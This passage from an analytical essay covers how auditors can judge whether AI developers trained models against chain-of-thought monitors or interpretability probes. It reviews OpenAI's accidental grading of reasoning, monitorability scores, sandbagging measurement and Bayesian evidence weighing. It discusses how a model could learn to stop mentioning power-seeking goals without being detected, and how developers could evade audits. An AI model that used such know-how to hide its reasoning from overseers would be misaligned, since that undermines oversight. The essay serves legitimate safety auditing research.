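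OpenAI then tested whether this had made the models' reasoning less useful to monitors. It compared graders that could see the reasoning with graders that couldn't. The two agreed about as often as two graders that couldn't see it and had slightly different prompts. Any effect of seeing the reasoning was therefore too small to distinguish from the effect of rewording the grader's prompt.

OpenAI also tracked a monitorability score across the affected stages of training. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang et al., 2026) defines a model as monitorable if a monitor can predict some property of its behaviour from its reasoning. In its basic form, the paper's score multiplies the share of true cases the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases it passes. A monitor that catches 90% of true cases and passes 80% of innocent ones scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and a monitor that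 flags every case or no cases scores zero.

In some of these tests, researchers change a prompt in a way that should alter the model's behaviour, for example by adding a hint that points to a wrong answer. They run both versions 30 times and check whether a monitor can detect from the reasoning when the change had an effect.

This kind of score can fall even when a model isn't hiding anything. Late in one of OpenAI's large training runs, the score for sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) seemed to drop. Guan and colleagues found that the model had mostly stopped sandbagging, so there was little left for a monitor to detect. The test was still counting problems on which the model did worse by chance with the altered prompt.

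If the model gives a wrong answer in 9 of 30 runs with the original prompt and 12 of 30 with the altered one, the gap is 10 percentage points, but the standard error is about 12, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Guan and colleagues now use 18 of the 30 runs of each version to check that the gap is at least nearly two standard errors, and the other 12 to compute the score. With this correction, fewer than 10% of the problems qualified from about step 600 onward, and the researchers no longer report a score for those steps. An auditor who relied on the uncorrected scores might have accused OpenAI of teaching the model to conceal its reasoning.

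For the models in the May disclosure, the monitorability score stayed fairly constant throughout the affected stages. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, presumably without letting the grader see the reasoning, and the score did not change. This second run is close to a matched control, but it is the only one. OpenAI did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

OpenAI ran several experiments on how much grading it takes to change a model's reasoning. In all but one, the grading affected more samples than it had for any of the released models, and the properties OpenAI measured still didn't change.

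### What Redwood accepted and what it couldn't rule out

Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. The reviewer considered the models riskier to deploy after learning that OpenAI had graded their reasoning, but the evidence removed about 80% of that added concern. Before seeing the evidence, the reviewer had thought the grading might have had a huge, easily measured effect. The grader comparison and the steady monitorability scores ruled that out.

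They could not rule out a rare effect. Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking had mentioned a power-seeking goal in 0.1% of the episodes that the faulty grader scored, and the grader had marked down only those episodes. The model might then have learned to stop mentioning the goal without otherwise changing its reasoning.

OpenAI's published tests would probably have missed this. If two graders without access to the reasoning disagree 3% of the time because of their prompts, comparing them can't reveal an extra disagreement in 1% of cases, let alone 0.1%. The monitorability score could also stay constant, because the model's reasoning would otherwise be unchanged. The reviewer guessed there was about a 3% chance that the grading had suppressed mentions of power-seeking goals or something similarly worrying. OpenAI staff told the reviewer that the 0.1% scenario was unlikely but couldn't share their reasons.

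Even in that scenario, the model's reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt to do damage, so monitoring would continue to work. OpenAI would mainly have lost evidence that the model had a bad goal.

Even such a weak signal could change a model in a big enough training run if its effects add up in proportion to the number of episodes, as the reviewer assumes. On that assumption, if seeing the reasoning accounts for a ten-thousandth as much variation in the reward as everything else together, 10,000 episodes would change the reasoning about as much as one episode in which the reasoning alone decides the reward. The reviewer knows of no strong evidence against the assumption but thinks that teams at the leading developers probably know much more about it.

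OpenAI didn't publish the size of its training run because the figure is commercially sensitive. For illustration, the reviewer supposes that the run involved 10 trillion tokens. If the faulty grader scored 1.5% of them, it scored 150 billion tokens. If access to the reasoning changed the grade for 1% of those, 1.5 billion tokens were affected, or 150 million if it changed the grade for 0.1%.

The reviewer thinks even the small affected share could plausibly amount to more reinforcement learning than almost any published study of this question has used. The reviewer overstates that share tenfold, though, by multiplying 1.5% by 0.1% and getting 1.5 in 10,000 instead of 1.5 in 100,000. The correct figure weakens the comparison, but nobody outside OpenAI can say whether it still holds without knowing the size of the run.

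OpenAI's experiments on grading pressure partly answer this concern, since most of them affected more samples than the real incidents did. The reviewer found them compelling for the properties OpenAI measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounds. But a model might stop mentioning a rare goal after much less training than it takes to change its general tone, so the reviewer wants OpenAI to test properties more like whether the model mentions such a goal.

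The verdict also depends on how far the reader trusts OpenAI, because some of its statements rest on evidence it didn't share. The reviewer found the report very reasonable if those statements are right, and somewhat weaker without them. To a reader who suspects OpenAI of publishing only the favourable results, the reviewer wrote, the report would be "absolutely not convincing". An auditor investigating a disputed promise has to be almost that suspicious, and would need to see the size of the run, the graders' scores and a sample of the episodes. Some of this can be negotiated, as when OpenAI added answers to the reviewer's most important questions after reading Redwood's first draft.

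### Whether anyone could have found the grading from the finished models

No published account describes anyone discovering one of these incidents by testing a finished model. OpenAI found its mistake by scanning past training runs, and METR's questions exposed the confusion over Opus 4. Anthropic doesn't explain how it found its two technical errors, but it describes them by the share of training episodes and the types of task they affected, which are facts about the training runs.

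Outsiders had drawn the wrong conclusion about OpenAI. After Anthropic's April disclosure, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its chains of thought free of this kind of pressure. It pointed out that OpenAI's models, such as the older o3, seemed quite willing to say they intended to misbehave. Soon afterwards, OpenAI disclosed that it had graded the reasoning of more recent models. Redwood may have been right about o3, but o3's openness was not evidence of how OpenAI had trained later models.

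Even a clear change in a model's reasoning wouldn't have shown what caused it. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that Claude models write down less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, mostly because of ordinary training. Claude sometimes reasons in its answers, and when training rewards a more polished answer, the effect can carry over to the chain of thought. Redwood similarly wrote in its review of the OpenAI incident that training on older models' outputs, or rewarding answers alone, could plausibly have affected monitorability more than the accidental grading did.

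OpenAI's tests flagged neither GPT-5.4 Thinking nor GPT-5.4 Instant, although OpenAI had graded the reasoning of both. These results are reassuring about the damage from grading, but they are evidence against using the tests to detect it. Two misses are too few to estimate a detection rate, since a test that catches three quarters of such models would still miss two in a row about 6% of the time. But they do show that a model's monitorability score can stay steady even when the developer graded the reasoning in 1.5% of episodes.

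Researchers need models on which such a test comes out positive to find out how sensitive it is. OpenAI's experiments, as Redwood describes them, found amounts of grading that didn't change the reasoning. These results support the view that a small exposure does little harm, but they don't show that the tests would have detected real harm. It would help to increase the amount of grading in small steps until the test detects a change.

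Suppose the test first detects a change after 5 million graded episodes. A model with 200,000 graded episodes would then be expected to test negative, so a negative result would be no evidence that the developer hadn't graded the reasoning. If the test detected a change after only 20,000 episodes, a negative result would be good evidence that the developer hadn't graded as many as 200,000.

An auditor can't assume these negative results hold for probes, because a penalty on D3's score throughout reinforcement learning might leave a much clearer trace than graders that happened to see some reasoning. The results are more comparable to an accident on the scale of OpenAI's. If a bug let D3's score into the rewards for 1.5% of Model A's episodes, tests on the finished model might well find nothing, but an auditor who read 199 random reward inputs would have a 95% chance of finding the bug.

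## How far a result should change a judgement about compliance

An auditor can't judge from a flag alone how likely it is that Model A's developer broke its promise. That also depends on how likely a breach seemed before the test and how often the test flags models whose developers kept their promises. Bayes' rule combines these numbers, but they are hard to get.

### From a test result to a probability

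The rule is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds are the probability that the developer broke the promise divided by the probability that the developer kept it. The prior odds are the odds before the test, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the developer broke the promise divided by its probability if the developer kept the promise. This ratio is detection rate / false alarm rate for a flag, and (1 − detection rate) / (1 − false alarm rate) for a clean result.

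Nobody has measured both the detection rate and the false-positive rate of a test for training against probes. The following calculation is only an illustration. It uses the rates of 0.90 and 0.11 that Hurtado measured for the two-signal audit of removed refusals, and assumes a 5% probability of a breach before the test. The prior odds are 0.05/0.95, or 1 to 19. A flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.11, or about 8.2, so it raises the odds to 8.2/19 ≈ 0.43, which is a probability of 0.43/1.43, or about 30%. A clean result has a likelihood ratio of 0.10/0.89, or about 0.11, and lowers the probability to about 0.6%.

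If 50 of 1,000 developers broke the promise, the test would flag 45 of those 50 and about 105 of the other 950. Only 30% of the flagged developers (45 of 150) would have broken the promise.

A flagged developer therefore has a 70% chance of being innocent here, even though the false alarm rate is only 11%. Mistaking the false alarm rate for the chance of innocence is called the prosecutor's fallacy. The Royal Statistical Society's *Letter from the President to the Lord Chancellor* (2002) discusses the case of Sally Clark, whom an English court wrongly convicted of murdering her two babies. An expert witness had put the frequency of two cot deaths in a family like hers at 1 in 73 million, and some newspapers reported this as the chance that the deaths were accidental. But double murders may be even rarer, so the jury needed to compare how likely the two explanations were.

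The prior makes a large difference:

| Probability of a breach before the test | After a flag | After a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 30% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 67% | 3% |
| 50% | 89% | 10% |

The auditor shouldn't choose the prior for everyone else. A regulator might set it from the developer's past conduct and incentives, which the tester doesn't need to know about. Under the Forensic Science Regulator's guidance for expert witnesses in England and Wales, *Forensic science activities* (2026), experts should not see information irrelevant to their task, such as previous convictions. If the tester and the regulator both allowed for a developer's past incidents, the incidents would count twice.

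### When the developer can prepare or try again

Suppose the developer can prepare for the test, and this lowers the detection rate to 0.20. A clean result then has a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.89, or about 0.90, and leaves the probability of a breach at about 4.5%. The auditor learns almost nothing from that result, which is the main argument for keeping some tests secret.

Repeated attempts have a similar effect. Suppose a developer penalises the model for setting off D3 in every training run, and each model has a 10% chance of passing. If the developer trains ten models, it has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of getting at least one that passes, which it can then submit. A compliant developer with ten models would almost certainly have one that passes. The table starts from a 5% prior and assumes that the auditor sees only the passing model.

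| Models trained | Chance that a non-compliant developer gets a pass | Probability of a breach after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 34% | 1.8% |
| 10 | 65% | 3.3% |
| 27 | 94% | 4.7% |

Numbers like these are realistic. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models, let a few companies test several models privately and publish only the final version's score. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. According to *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026), Meta tested 27 variants of Llama 4 before one release and chose the best.

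An outsider usually can't learn how many variants a company tried, so the second of these papers calculates how much hidden selection there could be before a claim no longer holds. An auditor can state a similar limit. If a regulator wants the probability of a breach to be below 2%, a clean result is good enough as long as the company made no more than four attempts. This assumes that the attempts succeed or fail independently. Ten nearly identical models would mostly pass or fail together, so the chance of at least one pass would be closer to 10% than to the 65% for independent attempts.

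The auditor should also ask for the results of the failed attempts. Suppose one model fails and the next passes. If the attempts are independent, this sequence has a probability of 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09 for a non-compliant developer and 0.11 × 0.89 ≈ 0.098 for a compliant one. The failure and the pass nearly cancel out, leaving the probability of a breach at 4.6%. An auditor who saw only the pass would put it at 0.6%.

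*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* argues that retrying after a failed test doesn't have to weaken the test. In its example, a developer has a list of training ideas, 90% of which produce misaligned models. The developer trains a model using an idea picked at random, runs a test that is right 90% of the time, and tries another idea if the model fails. The first model to pass has a 50% chance of being aligned, regardless of how many failed before it.

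Retrying works because each new idea gives another chance of producing an aligned model. A commenter objected that real ideas may tend to work or fail together. The problem is worse for a developer whose reward code penalises D3 in every run, because none of the new models can be compliant. Retrying would be much less concerning if the developer removed the penalty after the first failure and went back to a checkpoint from before the penalty was applied.

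### Why several signs can't simply be multiplied

Suppose two tests flag Model A, one because D3 lost accuracy and the other because its raw scores fell. Each has a detection rate of 0.90 and a false alarm rate of 0.11. If their errors were independent, the auditor could multiply the likelihood ratios to get 8.2 × 8.2, or about 67, which would raise the probability of a breach from 5% to 78%.

But ordinary safety training can cause both signs. In this invented example, it accounts for most of the false alarms on both tests.

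| Result | Models flagged out of 1,000 (promise broken) | Models flagged out of 1,000 (promise kept) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test flags | 900 | 110 | 8.2 |
| Both flag, if errors are independent | 810 | 12 | 67 |
| Both flag, with shared causes | 870 | 104 | 8.4 |

If the two flags share causes, the second raises the probability of a breach only from 30% to 31%. Treating them as independent would repeat the mistake of the expert witness in the Sally Clark case, who squared the frequency of one cot death, about 1 in 8,500, to get 1 in 73 million for two. The Royal Statistical Society pointed out that unknown genetic or environmental factors may make a second cot death in the same family much more likely.

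When two tests share causes of error, a second clean result is also weaker evidence of compliance. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) measures a second check by the share of faults it catches among those the first one missed. In the example, the first test misses 100 breaches and the second catches only 30 of them. A second clean result lowers the probability of a breach from 0.6% to 0.4%, compared with 0.07% if the errors were independent.

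Multiplying likelihood ratios is sometimes valid. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) describes an audit of whether a provider faithfully reports what its model generates. The audit multiplies the likelihood ratios from many replies, assuming that the model generates each reply independently, given the queries. Under this assumption, the auditor can continue collecting replies and still keep the chance of ever falsely flagging a faithful provider below a chosen limit.

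More texts or layers don't provide independent evidence about Model A. The auditor can run both tests on every control and count how often they flag the same ones, but a small set of controls will produce too few flags to estimate this overlap well. It is safer to combine the measurements into one score, as Hurtado did, and measure that score's error rates.

### When the error rates are themselves uncertain

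Hurtado's rates have wide 95% intervals, from 0.81 to 0.96 for detection and from 0.03 to 0.22 for false alarms. The lowest detection rate and highest false alarm rate give a likelihood ratio of 3.7, while the opposite extremes give 32. With a 5% prior, a flag could therefore raise the probability that the model was trained against interpretability tools to anywhere from 16% to 63%. That range is a little too wide, since both rates are unlikely to be at their extremes together.

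The auditor of Model A has less to go on. Suppose Model A scores worse than all 20 matched controls, and assume a detection rate of 0.90. There are two reasonable ways to handle the false alarm rate:

- Use the highest rate that the controls leave possible at 95% confidence, which is 14%. The likelihood ratio is then at least 6.5, and the probability of a breach rises to at least 25%.
- Use the 1 in 21 chance that an innocent model would score worse than all 20 controls. The likelihood ratio is then about 19, and the probability rises to 50%.

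In a 2016 report on forensic science, PCAST, a council that advised the US president on science and technology, recommended giving juries the upper limit. The second method averages over the uncertainty to produce a single number.

Forensic scientists disagree about whether a single likelihood ratio is enough. Lund and Iyer (2017), in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, argue that an expert's ratio depends on personal choices, so a juror has no reason to adopt it as their own. They want experts to show the range of ratios that different reasonable models would give.

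Gittelson, Berger and colleagues (2018), in *A response to “Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence”*, call this a straw man, because nobody expects jurors to adopt an expert's ratio unquestioned. Jurors can accept, reject or modify it after cross-examination. Gittelson and colleagues also deny that a likelihood ratio has a true value, and regard it as a judgement about orders of magnitude. They consider it good practice to check different statistical models, but say this often covers only a small part of the possible variation.

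Both sides want experts to disclose their assumptions. The auditor of Model A should report both calculations, since a regulator who saw only the 50% figure wouldn't know that an equally defensible method gives 25%.

The assumed detection rate of 0.90 is a bigger problem. By PCAST's standard, a forensic match has no value as evidence until someone has measured how often the method is right and wrong. Experience with the method can't replace that measurement. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit testified to an error rate of one in 11 million, because the unit had made 11 million identifications and knew of only one mistake. That figure assumed the unit had found every mistake. Gittelson and colleagues would allow an expert to give a likelihood ratio without such measurements if the expert considers how probable the findings are under both hypotheses. PCAST's standard is better for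 a public accusation. A rough estimate is enough for a request to see records, because the request would harm an innocent developer much less.

The detection rate also depends on how much the probe was used in training. Suppose the 5% prior is split evenly between a heavy penalty throughout training and brief accidental use of the probe. The test detects the heavy penalty 90% of the time, but flags accidental use no more often than it flags models that weren't trained against the probe. A clean result then lowers the probability of a heavy penalty from 2.5% to 0.3% but leaves the probability of accidental use at about 2.6%.

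Some tests can detect small exposures. Zhang and colleagues cite research that could detect training on watermarked text when only 5% of the text carried the watermark. But watermarks are designed to be detected, unlike a penalty on a probe's score. OpenAI's tests on GPT-5.4 Thinking detected no effect from grading the reasoning in 1.5% of episodes. A report of a clean result should therefore include the smallest exposure that the test has reliably detected in models with known histories.

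### Wording the verdict

The Forensic Science Regulator prefers a numerical likelihood ratio where there is enough data, rounded to one significant figure below 10 and two above. When the data are limited, the expert should give an order of magnitude and a phrase from a fixed scale:

| Likelihood ratio | How much more probable the findings are under one hypothesis |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | No more probable |
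| 3–10 | Slightly more probable |
| 10–100 | More probable |
| 100–1,000 | Much more probable |
| 1,000–10,000 | Very much more probable |

On this scale, the ratio of 8.2 from the first example would count as "slightly more probable". If the developer could prepare for the test and the detection rate fell to 0.20, a flag would have a ratio of 1.8, and the auditor would have to report that the test doesn't help. The phrases describe only the evidence, so under the guidance experts add that their findings don't show which hypothesis is more likely.

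An auditor could use three verdicts. The figures in the sample wordings are invented or come from the examples above.

| Verdict | Sample wording | What it justifies | What it can't justify alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent with the promise | "We found no sign that a probe influenced training. This is about nine times more probable if the developer kept its promise, assuming that it made one attempt and couldn't prepare. We would probably miss a penalty on under 10% of episodes." | Routine spot checks of the training records | A statement that the developer kept its promise |
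| Unexplained | "Model A scored worse than all 20 controls. If our test catches 90% of breaches, this is roughly 6 to 20 times more probable if a probe influenced training. No ordinary change that we tested explains it." | A demand for reward code, logs and checkpoints, and more controls | A public accusation, a fine or a blocked release |
| Inconsistent with the promise | "In 12 of the 100 segments we replayed, the reward code subtracted D3's score. The developer had not disclosed this." | A formal finding that a probe influenced training, and a wider investigation that includes earlier models | A finding that the developer acted deliberately, or that the model is dangerous |

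The first label can mislead readers if it appears without the rest of its wording. The Forensic Science Regulator lists "consistent with" among the phrases to avoid when a suspect has given no account, because the findings may be just as consistent with the alternative. Similarly, a clean result is consistent with both compliance and a breach that the test missed.

The second verdict is strong enough to justify demanding records, which can sharply change the estimated probability of a breach. Suppose a flag has raised that probability to 30%, and the auditor then checks the records in a way that would catch 95% of breaches. If the check finds nothing, the probability falls to about 2%. Multiplying is more defensible here, because the safety training that disturbs a probe has no effect on what an auditor reads in the reward code.

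Tests on the finished model will rarely justify the third verdict. If the prior probability that the developer broke its promise is 5%, even a result with a likelihood ratio of 100 leaves a 16% chance that the promise was kept. Showing that a test achieves that ratio would take more than 299 matched controls with no false alarms, so in practice the auditor needs evidence from records.

Even then, the auditor should leave some conclusions to others. Under the British guidance, an expert can testify that someone has a wound, but only the court can decide whether it amounts to the crime of wounding. Similarly, an auditor can report that D3's score was part of the reward and leave it to a regulator to decide whether anyone acted in bad faith.

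If the auditor often reaches no conclusion, the false alarm rate should include only the cases with a conclusion. PCAST gives the extreme example of a method that produces 990 inconclusive results and ten false matches in 1,000 tests. Including all 1,000 tests gives a false alarm rate of 1%, even though every conclusion the method reached was wrong.

### The developer's right of reply

The auditor should hear the developer's explanation before reaching a verdict, because it can change the likelihood ratio. When a suspect offers no account, the Forensic Science Regulator allows the expert to assume one, such as "he did not do it", but the expert must disclose the assumption and offer to revisit the evaluation. The Regulator warns that a bare denial tends to make the evidence look as strong as possible.

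Lund and Iyer explain that the denominator of the likelihood ratio averages over all the innocent explanations, weighted by how plausible each one is. Suppose that ten of every 100 innocent models had heavy honesty training, and that the test flags six of those ten and five of the other 90. The overall false alarm rate is then 11%, and a flag raises the probability of a breach from 5% to 30%.

The developer replies that Model A had heavy honesty training. If the records confirm this, the relevant false alarm rate is 60%, the likelihood ratio falls to 1.5, and the probability of a breach falls to about 7%. If the records show no such training, the relevant rate is about 5.6%, and the probability rises to 46%. The auditor therefore has to check the explanation rather than just report it alongside the verdict.

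The developer needs the draft verdict and the evidence behind it to give a useful answer. If the developer cites honestly trained models that the test also flags, the auditor should accept them as evidence only after confirming that no probe influenced their training. The published report should include the developer's answer and explain any change the auditor made in response.

A developer may also refuse to answer or to hand over records. A refusal is evidence of a breach only to the extent that developers who broke their promises refuse more often than those who kept them. If 60% of the first group and 40% of the second would refuse, perhaps to protect trade secrets, the likelihood ratio is only 1.5, and the refusal raises a 30% probability of a breach to 39%. The auditor should report the refusal separately from the test result.
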